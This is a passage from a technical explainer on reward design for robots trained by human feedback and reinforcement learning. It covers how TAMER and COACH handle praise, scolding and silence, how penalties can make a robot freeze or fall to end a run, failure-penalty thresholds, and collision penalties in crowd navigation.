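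TAMER handles such changes badly, as MacGlashan and colleagues showed on a physical TurtleBot, a small wheeled robot with a camera. They used many quick rewards to teach it to stay still when it saw a ball, then taught it to drive forward when it saw a cylinder. When it saw both, it correctly stayed still, but after the trainer rewarded it once for this, it drove forward. TAMER had predicted strong praise for staying, so one mild reward lowered the prediction. With made-up numbers, if the predictions are 4 for staying and 3 for driving and α is 0.5, a single +1 lowers the prediction for staying to 4 + 0.5 × (1 − 4) = 2.5, so the robot drives forward because that prediction is now higher.

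The same arithmetic applies to scolding. If the parent has shouted at the kitchen robot for passing the child, the robot might predict feedback of −4 for doing it again. A quiet "no" is milder than that, so it raises the prediction, say to −2.5. If the robot predicts −3 for every other action, it will pass the child again. Under COACH, by contrast, any "no" makes the action less likely.

COACH also did better than TAMER in the rest of the TurtleBot trials. The robot chose an action every 33 milliseconds, and the trainer gave feedback with a game controller. With COACH, the robot learned five behaviours in less than two minutes each. With TAMER, it learned the three simpler ones but failed at the two that the trainer built up from parts, and it tended to forget old lessons as it learned new ones. One of the researchers did all the training, and the results are descriptive, so they are weak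 evidence of how well an ordinary family would do.

TAMER has nevertheless worked on a physical robot. Knox and colleagues used it to teach Nexi, a wheeled humanoid, five ways of moving in response to an object the trainer carried. One or a few strongly negative signals early in training could have taught Nexi to avoid an action completely, even in places where the action was right. To prevent this, the researchers shrank each remembered signal towards zero when Nexi was in a different place from where it had received the signal. If one of the two measurements that described the object's position had changed by its full range, a −1 counted as only −0.5. Here too, the only trainer was one of the researchers.

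COACH depends on the person knowing what the robot usually does. MacGlashan and colleagues point out that a trainer cannot see the robot's policy directly and has to judge it by watching. A parent who still thinks the robot rushes will keep praising it for creeping past the child, and each "good" will make creeping more likely and waiting less likely. A parent with fixed standards who says "good" to both creeping and waiting causes a similar problem, because COACH then strengthens whichever one the robot happens to do.

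### What silence means

People do not comment on everything a robot does. A robot that counts silence as 0 learns from it, whether or not the designer intended this. If the robot predicted praise, the 0 lowers its estimate of the action's value, and if it predicted scolding, the 0 raises that estimate. Loftin, Peng and colleagues (2014), in *Learning Something from Nothing*, argue that the correct interpretation of silence depends on the trainer's habits. Silence means "wrong" from someone who usually praises correct actions and ignores mistakes, and "right" from someone who only scolds.

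Loftin and colleagues ran three studies in which people trained a virtual animal or object to run towards whatever approached it from the edge of the screen. Participants could reward, punish or do nothing. They sorted the training sessions by whether the trainer had responded to more than half of the correct actions and whether the trainer had responded to more than half of the incorrect ones. The table combines the counts from the three studies.

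| Trainer's habit | Sessions in the first two studies | Sessions in the third study |
|---|---|---|
| Usually praises and usually scolds | 93 | 446 |
| Usually praises, seldom scolds | 125 | 59 |
| Usually scolds, seldom praises | 6 | 4 |
| Seldom does either | 3 | 10 |

The first two studies included many experienced dog trainers, who often learn to teach by reward alone, while the third recruited workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. In both groups, hardly anyone taught by scolding alone, so silence meant "wrong" far more often than "right". The mix of habits was much the same whether the learner looked like a dog or a robot.

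RLIF penalises only interventions, so it treats silence as approval. That may suit a supervisor who has only a stop button, but these sessions suggest that people who can also give praise will seldom use silence to signal approval. When nobody is watching the robot, silence is not feedback.

Loftin and colleagues turned the idea into a probability model. Let μ₊ (mu plus) be the chance that the trainer says nothing after an action they consider right, μ₋ (mu minus) the chance that they say nothing after one they consider wrong, and ε the chance that they misjudge an action. Then

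P(silence, if the action was right) = (1 − ε)μ₊ + εμ₋

P(silence, if the action was wrong) = εμ₊ + (1 − ε)μ₋

Suppose the parent misjudges 5% of actions and stays silent after 10% of the actions they judge right and 90% of those they judge wrong. The probability of silence is then 0.14 after a right action and 0.86 after a wrong one, so silence is about six times as likely when the robot has made a mistake. If the parent mainly scolds, staying silent after 90% of the actions they judge right and 10% of those they judge wrong, silence is about six times as likely when the robot has done well. If the two rates are equal, the robot can learn nothing from silence about whether it acted correctly.

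The robot can estimate a trainer's habits from situations in which it already knows the right action, but those habits can change during training. In the first study, trainers switched from mostly praising to both praising and scolding in about 16% of sessions. Findings also conflict on whether people give less feedback over time. MacGlashan and colleagues cite several studies in which trainers gave less, while Thomaz and colleagues found that the amount of feedback per action rose over the first three quarters of training, apparently because people noticed that their feedback was working.

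In *Language and Policy Learning from Human-delivered Feedback*, Peng, Loftin and colleagues (2015) used the same model to infer which task the trainer wanted done. Thirty Mechanical Turk workers taught a virtual dog to follow commands such as moving a blue chair to a purple room. The researchers told the workers that a punishment could signal that the dog should consider a different task. The dog learned the right behaviour in 90% of tasks, but in only 78% when it moved in small, fast steps, which left people less time to respond to each step.

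For the kitchen robot, a "no" beside the child would then count as evidence against "take the shortest route" and in favour of "keep hot things away from people". The second goal would also guide the robot in rooms where nobody had scolded it, so this approach comes closer to teaching the intended value than any of the three simpler rules. But the robot can only choose among the goals its designer listed, and if none of them involves people, scolding can't lead it to the right one.

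### Feedback about the next action or the last few seconds

All of these methods have to match feedback to the action it refers to. People typically take 0.2 to 0.8 seconds to react. TAMER spreads each signal over the actions in that window. On the TurtleBot, COACH assigned the signal to what the robot had been doing about 0.2 seconds earlier and gave older actions a progressively smaller share. Nearly all of the failed training sessions with Nexi happened because the trainer was mistaken about what the robot was doing or sensing. For example, Nexi took a moment to start turning after choosing to turn, so feedback could be matched to the wrong action. Knox and colleagues made each action last longer and added an alarm that sounded when the robot lost track of the object.

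A longer window does not help if the person's feedback is about a future action. Thomaz and colleagues let participants attach feedback to a particular object and told them that all messages were feedback on what the robot, Sophie, had done. Yet 15 of the 18 participants rewarded an empty bowl or baking tray while it was still on the shelf in front of Sophie, which only makes sense as a hint to pick it up. For eight participants, fewer than half of the messages attached to objects concerned the last object Sophie had used.

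This can reverse the meaning of a "no". Suppose the kitchen robot is waiting for the child to move, and the parent sees its arm start to swing and says "no" to stop it from setting off. All three rules apply the "no" to what the robot has just done, which was to wait, so the parent has punished the behaviour they wanted.

Newer evidence comes from people who could take over the controls. In the study behind *Q-OIL*, eight people who knew how to operate robots supervised a simulated arm on three tasks while it learned, which produced about 200,000 recorded steps. The researchers used a separately trained value function to score the robot's actions. At the moment of takeover, the action was hardly worse than at other times, but the robot's estimated chances had levelled off or dropped over the preceding steps. They describe this with a simple model:

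chance of takeover = α if V(now) − V(k steps ago) < δ, and β otherwise

Here α and β are probabilities that the researchers set from the recorded takeovers, k is the length of the stretch and δ is the least progress that counts as satisfactory. On held-out data, the model caught 61% of the steps with interventions, compared with 45% for a model based on single bad actions. It also raised many false alarms. Only 17.5% of the steps it flagged had a real intervention, compared with 11.4% for the other model. Nobody could get hurt in these tasks, but a parent would surely stop a robot with a hot pan before its progress stalled.

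If people do take over after the robot stalls, penalizing the last step before the takeover blames an action that was no worse than the others. Copying the person is also risky, because 30% of the takeovers in the study left the robot further from finishing than before. *Q-OIL* therefore gives only a small bonus to the actions people take while in control. The robot keeps two value estimates so that the bonus doesn't spread backwards and reward the mistakes that led to the takeover. One is trained on the task's own reward. The other adds the bonus but takes its predictions of future reward from the first. In a simulated grid without this separation, the bonus raised the values of all the places the robot had visited, and the robot got stuck on the way to its goal.

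## When standing still or ending early scores best

A correctly targeted penalty can still teach a robot to do nothing. If each attempt at a task loses points on average, a robot that never tries scores better than one that does. If every step of a run loses points, a robot can score best by falling over, because the fall ends the run.

### The arithmetic of inaction

Suppose success pays 10 points, the movement costs 1, a crash costs C and standing still pays 0. Every attempt ends in success or a crash, and the robot pays for the movement either way. If it crashes with probability p, an attempt is worth, on average,

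10 × (1 − p) − 1 − C × p

With a crash penalty of C points, a skilled robot that crashes in 10% of its attempts averages 8 − 0.1C points per attempt, and a novice that crashes in 60% averages 3 − 0.6C. If C is 20, the skilled robot averages 6 points and the novice averages −9, so the novice scores better by standing still, which earns 0. For a robot that crashes with probability p, attempting the task and standing still score the same when C = 9/p − 10.

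| Crash rate | Value of an attempt if C is 20 | Crash cost above which standing still scores better |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | −9 | 5 |
| 50% | −6 | 8 |
| 40% | −3 | 12.5 |
| 30% | 0 | 20 |
| 20% | 3 | 35 |
| 10% | 6 | 80 |

For a novice that could reach a 10% crash rate with practice, any C between 5 and 80 creates a learning trap, even though practice would eventually gain more points than it loses. If C is 20 and the crash rate falls evenly from 60% to 10% over 100 attempts, those attempts lose about 150 points in total, and the next 25 skilled attempts recover them. But the value estimate for trying is based only on attempts so far, so it leaves out the improvement that more practice would bring. Once the estimate is well below 0, the robot stops trying and gets no new experience that could correct it.

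If C is above 80 and no amount of practice gets the crash rate below 10%, standing still is the best policy under the reward the designer wrote. At a C of 100, even the skilled robot loses 2 points per attempt. When the task involves a pan of boiling oil in a room full of children, the parent may also want the robot to stand still. A designer can check whether the robot is in a trap or standing still really scores best by starting it with a competent policy, perhaps one copied from demonstrations, and continuing the training. If the robot keeps working, it was in a trap before. If it drifts back to standing still, the reward probably favours inaction.

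Effort penalties can have the same effect without any crashes. In *Visualizing Movement Control Optimization Landscapes*, Hämäläinen, Toikka and colleagues (2019) studied a simulated rod that a motor has to balance upright. The penalty at each step was the square of the rod's angle from upright, plus the square of the motor's torque multiplied by a weight w. The controller applied a torque of θ times the angle. Because θ was its only parameter, the researchers could plot the average penalty for each value of θ. The penalty was lowest at about θ = −0.1, where the motor pushes the rod back towards upright. There was a second dip near 0, where the motor does almost nothing and the rod hangs down. An algorithm that starts near the second dip and makes small improvements will settle there. Raising w made the two dips more nearly equal, so even an algorithm that searched widely was more likely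 to end up in the wrong one. The researchers compare the hanging rod to a simulated humanoid resting on the ground, which easily happens when the effort penalty is too high.

Andersson and Doherty (2019), in *Deep RL for Autonomous Robots*, found a similar trap with collision penalties. Their simulated robot was a point that could move in any direction, with no inertia. It lost points for its distance from a goal and far more for overlapping with round obstacles. In one test they placed it close to a bad local minimum, a solution that no small change improves. PPO, a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm, settled there four times out of five, even with the random variation in its actions set high. When the obstacles don't move, this means the robot gets stuck and keeps losing points for its distance from the goal, so standing still did not earn the best available score. The test was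 very small, and the researchers had chosen the starting point to provoke the failure.

### Ending a run to escape its costs

Many training programs end a run when the robot falls, then put it back at the start. Suppose a robot pays 0.1 points per step for as long as it stays up, and γ is 0.99. If it stays up for ever, its return is

−0.1 / (1 − 0.99) = −10

If a fall carries a penalty of 5 and ends the run, a robot that falls immediately scores −5. The longer it stays up before falling, the worse it scores, and a fall after 100 steps gives about −8.2. In Knox and Stone's maze, a punished robot could end the run only by reaching the goal, but a walking robot can also end it by falling.

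Hämäläinen and colleagues produced this effect with their rod by ending each run as soon as the rod tilted more than 2 radians (about 115 degrees) from upright. This removed the dip at the hanging position, which the rod could no longer reach. But a new dip appeared at a θ of 0.5, where the motor pushes the rod in the direction it is already leaning, so the run ends quickly and the penalties stop. They warn that combining early endings with negative rewards is dangerous, and say earlier researchers had not emphasised this enough.

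A designer can remove the new dip with a penalty for ending early. In the example above, the penalty would have to exceed 10. The designer can instead add an alive bonus, a fixed reward for every step in which the robot stays up. A bonus of 0.15 turns the loss of 0.1 per step into a gain of 0.05, so staying up forever scores 5 and falling at any point lowers the total. The designer can also convert each cost into a positive reward with the formula e^(−cost). A cost of 0 becomes a reward of 1, a cost of 1 becomes 0.37 and a cost of 4 becomes 0.02. Since the reward never drops below 0, a longer run never scores worse. Hämäläinen and colleagues recommend this conversion as a default because it leaves no penalty or bonus to tune, although it slowed learning in their tests.

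Researchers who train simulated bodies have used positive rewards this way. In *DeepMimic* (2018), which trained animated characters to copy recorded movements, a fall ended the run and the character got zero reward for the remaining time. Ending the run also kept the training data from filling up with characters struggling on the ground. *An Adaptable Approach to Learn Realistic Legged Locomotion without Examples* (2021) multiplied a survival score of 0 or 1 by an energy score between 0 and 1, so wasted energy could shrink the reward but never make it negative.

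A remedy for early ending can make standing still score best again. Suppose the robot loses 0.1 points per step for standing still, for a total of −10, and F points for a fall, which ends the run. Because a fall also avoids the 10-point loss, it has roughly the same effect as a crash penalty of F − 10 in the earlier table. If F is below 10, falling beats standing. If F is above 15, a novice with a 60% crash rate scores better by standing still than by trying. The designer has to keep F between 10 and 15 until the robot improves. Once the crash rate is down to 10%, F can be anything from 10 to 90. An alive bonus shifts this range without widening it. A bonus of 0.1 per step adds 10 points to what the robot loses in a fall, so the novice's range becomes 0 to 5.

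### How large a failure penalty has to be

*Safe Value Functions* (Massiani, Heim and colleagues, 2021) works out in general when a penalty is large enough to prevent failure. The viability kernel is the set of situations from which a robot can still avoid failure forever. A walking robot leaves the kernel once it has tipped too far to recover, which can be well before it fails by hitting the floor.

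They prove that there is always a finite threshold for the penalty, provided there is a limit to how long an unavoidable failure can take. With any larger penalty, the best policy never fails if it starts inside the kernel, and it also earns the highest return of all policies that never fail. If time runs in steps, the threshold is

F\* = [R(doomed) × (1 − γᵀ⁺¹) / (1 − γ) + (R(leave) − R(stay)) / γ − V(worst)] / γᵀ

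T is the largest number of steps that can pass between failure becoming unavoidable and failure happening. R(doomed) is the highest reward per step during that time. R(leave) is the highest reward for any step after which failure is unavoidable, and R(stay) is the lowest reward for a step after which it is still avoidable. V(worst) is the return of the best failure-free policy from the worst situation in the kernel.

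Suppose that when the robot penalized 0.1 per step starts to topple, its motors go limp and the penalty stops. R(doomed) and R(leave) are then 0, R(stay) is −0.1 and, with γ at 0.99, V(worst) is −10. The formula gives a threshold of about 10.1 / 0.99ᵀ. With γ at 0.9, V(worst) is only −1, and the threshold is about 1.1 / 0.9ᵀ.

| Steps from losing balance to hitting the floor | Threshold if γ is 0.99 | Threshold if γ is 0.9 |
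|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.1 | 1.1 |
| 10 | 11.2 | 3.2 |
| 50 | 16.7 | 216 |
| 100 | 27.6 | about 42,000 |

The division by γᵀ causes the growth. A penalty that arrives T steps after the robot's mistake counts for only γᵀ of its size when the mistake is made, so the designer has to multiply it by 1/γᵀ to compensate. A low γ shrinks the benefit of escaping the running costs, but it shrinks a distant penalty far more. Massiani and colleagues therefore advise penalising the earliest sign of an unavoidable failure, such as a walking robot tipping too far, rather than waiting until the robot hits the ground.

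Losing points inside the viability kernel can also encourage failure, because it lowers V(worst) and often R(stay), which raises the threshold in the formula. Massiani and colleagues illustrate this with a robot on a shelf. The robot loses 1 point per second until it reaches the far end, and crossing the whole shelf takes five seconds. If it drives off the near edge, it gains 1 point per second until it breaks on the floor. Suppose a reward one second away counts for about 37% of its size. The penalty for breaking must then be more than about 4.4 if the fall takes one second, 13.7 if it takes two, and 39 if it takes three.

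Looking further ahead helps this robot only up to a point. With a one-second fall, the threshold is about 27 if rewards lose most of their weight within a quarter of a second. It drops to about 4.3 if that takes two seconds, then rises to about 5.4 if it takes ten. A robot that looks further ahead gives more weight to the floor, but also to the five seconds of losses on the way across.

In another example, Massiani and colleagues computed thresholds for a simulated satellite that fails if it crashes or drifts out of radio range. They used three rewards, all with γ at 0.6:

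- With 1 point for being exactly at the right distance and at rest, and 0 otherwise, any penalty above 0 was enough.
- With 1 point whenever the satellite was near the right distance, at any speed, the penalty had to be at least 111. The satellite could pass through that region too fast to be saved and still collect points.
- With a loss of 1 point for high speed and a further loss for using the thruster, the penalty had to be at least 136.

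Designers add hints like the second and third rewards to speed up learning. Each requires a failure penalty more than a hundred times larger than one that was enough for the simplest reward, even though it looks harmless.

In theory, a penalty above the threshold can be as large as the designer likes. But the theorem guarantees the best policy among those that never fail, and sometimes the only such policy is to stand still. If every attempt carries a 10% risk of a crash, however skilled the robot, it can only be sure of never crashing by making no attempt. The proof assumes that an action in a given situation always has the same result. Massiani and colleagues expect it to extend to unpredictable surroundings as long as the robot can still rule out failure, and expect penalties to do harm where it cannot. They also warn that very large penalties can make exploration worse, and leave open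 whether any finite penalty is enough when a neural network stores the policy. The walking robots below all use neural networks.

### Legged robots that wait or stand still

Penalties can also make a robot postpone a task it can do. Rudin, Hoeller and colleagues (2022), in *Advanced Skills by Learning Locomotion and Local Navigation End-to-End*, trained the four-legged robot ANYmal to reach a target between 1 and 5 metres away. Each simulated run lasted six seconds. The robot received a reward for being near the target only in the last second, so that it could choose its route and pace. Throughout the run it was also penalised for collisions, motor torque and sudden movements, and these penalties were larger when it walked than when it stood still.

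The robot learned to wait until the last moment and then run to the target. Rudin and colleagues explain this by discounting. The reward comes at the same time no matter when the robot sets off, but a penalty counts for less the later it comes. Suppose walking to the target takes 100 time steps with a penalty of 0.01 points each, the discount factor γ is 0.99, and the reward begins at step 250. A robot that sets off at once has a discounted penalty of 0.63. If it waits for 150 steps first, the penalty for the same walk falls to 0.14. Even a late sprint that takes half as long and doubles the total penalty before discounting would have a discounted penalty of only 0.21. On a physical robot, the sprint would use the most energy of the three, because discounting doesn't reduce the energy the motors use.

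They fixed this with another penalty. The robot loses one point, before weighting, for every step in which it moves slower than 0.1 m/s while more than 0.5 m from the target. If the weighted penalty came to 0.01 per step in the example, the robot would lose 0.92 in total by waiting 150 steps and then walking, so it would do better to set off at once. This works when the robot has no reason to wait. In the kitchen, the parent wants the robot to wait halfway to the table while the child moves out of the way, and the penalty would punish that too.

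The designers also had to steer the robot's training in two other ways. Early on, Rudin and colleagues rewarded any movement towards the target, because a robot that never gets there by chance has nothing to learn from. They removed this reward once the robot earned half of the maximum task reward. They also had to make the final reward period long enough for the robot to come to a stable stop. With a shorter period, the robot learned to jump or lean towards the target just before time ran out. In simulation, the run ended before it hit the ground, but a physical robot would have crashed. After these corrections, the policies ran on a physical ANYmal.

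Whether standing still is attractive depends on what the main reward pays for it. The same group's earlier system, which Rudin, Hoeller and colleagues (2021), in *Learning to Walk in Minutes Using Massively Parallel Deep Reinforcement Learning*, describe, gave ANYmal a speed and a direction to follow. The score for speed was

e^(−error² / 0.25)

where the error is the difference between the commanded and the actual velocity in metres per second. A robot that stands still when the command is 1 m/s scores only 0.02 out of 1. At a command of 0.5 m/s it scores 0.37. If it also faces the right way, it gets the full 0.5 for not turning, which brings it to 0.87 out of a possible 1.5 before the other terms. It also avoids most of the penalties for movement. The wider the formula's tolerance, the more a stationary robot earns.

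None of the nine terms in this reward penalized falling. If the robot's body hit the ground, the run ended, and the robot lost whatever it would have earned afterwards. For a robot that follows its commands perfectly, this is a loss of about 3 points, given 50 steps per second and a γ of 0.99. A robot early in training, whose penalties outweigh its rewards, would gain by falling. The paper does not mention any special treatment of negative totals. LeggedGym-Ex, a later framework that builds on the code Rudin and colleagues released, does have an option to use only positive rewards. Its *legged robot config* documentation page gives the default as "True".

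A program can enforce such a setting by replacing every negative total for a step with 0. A robot that has just started training then gains nothing by falling, because staying up never lowers its score. But this also weakens the penalties. Suppose a step would have earned 0.02 points and the robot hits something, for a penalty of 10. The total becomes 0 instead of −9.98, so the collision lowers the robot's score by only 0.02 points. If the step would have earned nothing, the collision doesn't lower the score at all.

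Rudin and colleagues also avoided treating time-outs as failures during training. Each run lasted at most 20 seconds, but the robot had no information about the time left. If the program had treated a time-out like a fall, good walking would sometimes have seemed to end in a loss of all future reward. They added the predicted future return whenever time ran out, much as RIFT does for emergency stops. This raised the total reward by about 10 to 20%.

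Penalty weights that suit one robot can be wrong for another. When Rudin and colleagues moved from ANYmal to the Unitree A1, which weighs a quarter as much, they reduced the torque penalties, among other changes. RainJCloude's forum post *Legged robots stand still despite the rewards of tracking linear and angular* may describe a case where the weights did not fit. RainJCloude reported using ANYmal's reward functions to train a simulated Solo12, another four-legged robot. After several falls, it stood still instead of following its commands. A learning trap would produce this pattern, but a faulty robot model could too, and the post does not establish the cause.

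### Penalties that grow with skill

A designer could use the table of crash penalties to set a schedule, starting with a penalty below 5, raising it to just under 20 when the robot crashes in 30% of attempts, and approaching 80 only when the crash rate falls to 10%. Raising the penalty on fixed dates is risky because it may reach 20 while the robot still crashes in 40% of attempts. Each attempt would then lose 3 points on average, and the robot may stop trying just as it was improving.

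*GeCCo* (2025), a method for training legged robots to walk and handle objects, ties some of its penalties to progress. Their weight starts at 0 and rises with the difficulty level. A robot that completes at least ten stages of its task in a run moves up a level, and one that completes fewer than five moves down, which lowers the penalties again. A run also ends if the robot makes no progress for eight seconds. This deters stalling only if the robot expects to earn points by carrying on. If it expects to lose points, it can stand still for eight seconds to end the run and avoid further losses. Starting the penalties at 0 makes the robot less likely to expect a loss in the early levels, when it is worst at its task.

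Designers can also keep the penalty unchanged and make the task easier, so that the robot crashes less often. In the 2021 system, Rudin and colleagues moved a robot to harder ground when it had crossed its square of terrain, and to easier ground when it had covered less than half the distance its commands required. A robot that stood still was therefore soon back on ground where it was less likely to fall when it walked. They found it essential to start on easier terrain. *Mechanical Intelligence-Aware Curriculum Reinforcement Learning for Humanoids with Parallel Actuation* (2025) trains a humanoid to stay upright before training it to walk. In the final stage, the robot loses 1 point if it ends a run early. A separate term discourages unnecessary joint movement only when the commanded speed is close to zero, so the robot is rewarded for standing still only when told to.

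*CaT* (2024), another paper on legged robots, argues that ending a run at the first broken limit, such as too much torque in a joint, can make the robot overcautious and prevent it from learning how to recover. Its method instead gives each violation a probability δ of ending the robot's future rewards, with a larger δ for a larger violation. If the robot expects to earn 3 more points, a small violation with a δ of 0.1 lowers its expected total by 0.3 points. But if it expects to lose 10 more points, the same violation raises its expected total by 1 point.

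Large fixed penalties are still in use. *Learning Versatile Humanoid Manipulation with Touch Dreaming* (2026) applies one whenever a run ends early, to discourage falls, alongside rewards for keeping the humanoid's weight centred between its ankles. We can infer from such settings what designers try to prevent, but not how often a robot would fall or freeze without them. Starting training with a low crash penalty also has a drawback outside simulation, because the robot crashes more while the penalty stays low and somebody has to repair it.

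## Collision and proximity penalties around people

A robot that moves among people cannot be sure which paths are safe, because people move too and react to the robot. Its designer usually wants it to avoid contact and keep a comfortable distance, and may penalize collisions and closeness separately. The robot may then stand still in a crowd that a person would walk through, or pass so close to people that any unexpected movement causes a collision.

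### A standard reward for crowd navigation

Researchers mostly train crowd-navigation robots in simulation. *A New Trajectory-Oriented Approach to Enhancing Comprehensive Crowd Navigation Performance* (Zhou, Piao and colleagues, 2025) uses a reward of the usual form. In the table, d is the smallest gap in metres between the robot and any person during one time step.

| What happens in the time step | Reward |
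|---|---|
| The robot hits a person, which ends the run | −0.25 |
| The smallest gap is below 0.2 m | −0.1 + d/2 |
| The robot reaches its goal, which ends the run | +1 |
| Anything else | 0 |

The second row is a proximity penalty for coming close to someone without touching them. The penalty is 0.1 points just before contact, 0.05 points at a gap of 10 cm, and zero at 20 cm. It applies at every step, so five steps at 10 cm add up to the same loss as the collision penalty. But a collision also ends the run, so the robot loses its chance to earn the point for reaching the goal.

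This collision penalty is too small to make standing still attractive. A robot that hits someone in a share p of its attempts earns (1 − p) − 0.25p per attempt, if we ignore discounting and the proximity penalty. That stays above 0, the score for standing still, until p reaches 80%. *Robot Navigation in Constrained Pedestrian Environments using Reinforcement Learning* (Pérez-D'Arpino, Liu and colleagues, 2020) describes a simulated robot trained for corridors and doorways with a harsher penalty. It earned 1 point for reaching the goal, and lost 1 for a collision and 0.001 per step. With these rewards, standing still starts to score better at a collision rate of about 50%.

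The proximity penalty can matter more than the collision penalty. If a crowd is so dense that the robot can keep only 10 cm away from people, the proximity penalties from 20 steps cancel the whole reward for arriving.

### How researchers measure freezing

Zhou and colleagues count a run as a success if the robot reaches its goal without a collision, and as a timeout if it has not arrived after 30 seconds. They attribute timeouts mainly to the robot freezing. To measure discomfort, they also record how often the robot comes within half a metre of someone.

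A timeout rate depends on the time limit. Pérez-D'Arpino and colleagues allow 125 seconds, and *HiCrowd* (2026), a method that aligns a robot with the flow of a crowd, allows three times the duration of a straight run to the goal. A robot that drives in circles without stopping also times out, so *HiCrowd* measures stillness directly, as the percentage of time steps in which the robot's velocity drops to zero.

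Neither measure distinguishes freezing from sensible waiting. If the kitchen robot takes 20 seconds to deliver the pan and spends five of them waiting for the child to move, it stands still for 25% of the run, even though the parent wants it to wait. Collisions can also hide freezing. A run that ends in a collision after three seconds cannot time out, so a reckless robot may have a very low timeout rate.

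### The freezing robot problem

A robot can freeze even if it was never trained. In *Unfreezing the robot*, Trautman and Krause (2010) studied planners, which are programs that calculate a path from the robot's surroundings. When the surroundings are complex enough, the planner classifies every forward path as unsafe, and the robot stops or makes unnecessary evasive movements. They call this the freezing robot problem.

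According to *Sparse Interacting Gaussian Processes* (2017), nearly every system for navigating among people before 2010 used "predict-then-act", first predicting where each person would go and then looking for a path through the gaps. Pérez-D'Arpino and colleagues say that a stopped robot keeps replanning while people move around it.

Suppose three people walk side by side down a corridor 3 metres wide, towards a robot that is 60 cm wide. Each person takes up 50 cm, which leaves four gaps of 37.5 cm. Even if the planner predicts all three paths exactly, no gap is wide enough, so it stops the robot. But people usually make way. If one of the outer two moved 25 cm away from the wall as the robot approached, the gap there would grow to 62.5 cm and the robot could pass.

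Better predictions of each person's path would not help this planner. Trautman and Krause likewise found that neither the individual predictions nor their uncertainty contributed much to freezing. Trautman, Ma and colleagues later built a planner around a model of how people and robots cooperate to avoid collisions, and studied its performance in 488 runs among real people (*Robot Navigation in Dense Human Crowds*, 2013). Trautman concluded in his doctoral thesis, *Robot Navigation in Dense Crowds*, that a model of cooperation is critical for safe and efficient navigation in dense crowds.

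A robot that stops in a crowd may not have learned to avoid people, because a planner with no reward and no memory of earlier collisions may stop in the same place. To find out whether a penalty causes the stopping, researchers have to train the same robot with penalties of different sizes and compare how often it stops.

### Dense crowds and potential-based shaping

Zhang, Xu and Aggarwal (2026), in *Don't Freeze, Don't Crash*, compared planners with learned policies in a simulated arena 3 metres square. The robot had 100 time steps to reach a random goal. It trained among 11 to 16 pedestrians and was tested among up to 21, or 2.3 per square metre. Most of the earlier studies they list used densities of 0.4 or lower. An evenly spread crowd at 2.3 per square metre puts about seven people within a metre of the robot.

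They tested two planners. ORCA (optimal reciprocal collision avoidance) looks for a velocity that avoids collisions, assuming each party takes half the responsibility for this. The social force model steers the robot as if people pushed it away. Both planners received the exact position and velocity of every pedestrian, which the learned policies did not. LSTM-RL and SARL are earlier learning methods. Each table entry is the percentage of 500 runs in which the robot reached its goal without any collision.

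| Method | 11 pedestrians | 15 | 19 | 21 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New policy, with shaping | 96.2 | 94.8 | 93.6 | 86.4 |
| New policy, without shaping | 95.8 | 95.6 | 88.0 | 79.6 |
| LSTM-RL | 91.2 | 85.8 | 80.8 | 74.8 |
| SARL | 47.0 | 34.0 | 16.6 | 9.8 |
| ORCA | 95.2 | 92.8 | 83.6 | 74.8 |
| Social force model | 42.6 | 40.6 | 30.0 | 29.0 |

With shaping, the new policy moved slower than a low-speed threshold in less than 1% of time steps at every crowd density and reached its goal in more than 98% of runs, counting runs with collisions. ORCA stood still more often as the crowd grew, although Zhang and colleagues show its freezing rate only in a graph.

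They argue that large collision penalties can make a robot freeze, and they add a second reward that responds to people before any contact. Their method, potential-based shaping, assigns a number Φ(s) (capital phi), called the potential, to every situation s. The robot receives a reward for each change in potential from one situation, s, to the next, s′:

shaping reward = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

In this case the potential is

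Φ(s) = −w₁ × (distance to the goal) − η × (w₂ × C₁ + w₃ × C₂)

C₁ adds up a cost for each person in a small zone around the robot, and this cost rises steeply as the person gets closer. C₂ adds up smaller costs for people in a wider zone. The weights w₁, w₂ and w₃ are fixed. The factor η (eta) shrinks as more people surround the robot, so crowding alone does not make the costs outweigh the goal.

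Suppose the potential is −2 when the kitchen robot is next to the child and 0 when it is further away, and γ is 0.9. Stepping up to the child gives the robot a reward of 0.9 × (−2) − 0 = −1.8. Stepping away again gives it 0.9 × 0 − (−2) = 2, which is 1.8 after one step of discounting and exactly cancels the loss. With an ordinary proximity penalty, the robot would get nothing back for leaving.

This cancellation happens over a whole run. Every potential between the first and the last one appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, which leaves

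total shaping reward = γᵀ × Φ(last situation) − Φ(first situation)

where T is the number of steps. If the run is very long or the last potential is 0, only the second term remains, and it is the same for every policy. Ng, Harada and Russell proved in 1999 that such a reward therefore cannot change which policy is best. It can still help the robot learn, because approaching someone lowers its score immediately and the robot does not have to collide first. And since it makes a passage through the crowd no more expensive in total, it gives the robot no additional reason to stay out.

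Zhang and colleagues do not claim this guarantee for their own robot. The proof assumes that the robot observes the complete situation. Their robot observes only the nearest pedestrians and a summary of the rest, but the simulator calculates the potential from everyone's position. Because runs are limited to 100 steps, the last potential also stays in the sum, which favours ending a run near the goal.

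With up to 15 pedestrians, shaping made little difference. With 21, it raised the success rate by 6.8 points, about one standard deviation across the unshaped policy's five random seeds. Leaving out η removed most of the gain.

The policy without shaping still had the collision penalty, and it did better than ORCA with 21 pedestrians. A penalty of that size evidently did not stop the robot from crossing dense crowds. Zhang and colleagues did not try other penalty sizes, so their experiments do not test the claim that large penalties cause freezing.

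### Varying the size of the collision penalty

*Understanding reinforcement learned crowds* (2022) varies the collision penalty. The pedestrians themselves are the learners, and they all use the same policy. In the standard settings, an agent earns 10 points for reaching its goal. When 12 agents had to cross a circle, a collision penalty of about 0.05 worked best, and agents reached their goals less reliably when the penalty was much smaller or much larger.

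The researchers then raised the penalty to as much as 20 in a simulation of 50 agents where two corridors cross. At 20, fewer agents reached their goals and most stood still. The agents also used less energy than with any other penalty, so a designer who judged the crowd by its energy use would have picked the worst setting. With some other design choices, one group of agents walked to its goals while the other group never moved, and the success rate levelled off at 50%.

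A small collision penalty can be useful. *The One RING* (2024) trained one indoor navigation policy for robots with many different bodies. Collisions already slowed the robots down, and each extra step reduced their reward. Adding a collision penalty of 0.1 lowered the collision rate from 7.77% to 4.03% and raised the share of runs without any collision from 46.9% to 60.6%. The researchers describe the resulting policy as more conservative, but a robot can be more conservative without freezing, for example by taking a wider path around furniture.

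The crowd at the crossing may have been especially prone to freezing because even an agent that walked well could not rule out another bumping into it. Massiani and colleagues expected failure penalties to do harm in such conditions. The experiment does not show at which penalty between 1 and 20 the agents stopped walking, and that threshold would probably change with the other rewards and the time limit.

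### A robot arm that almost touches

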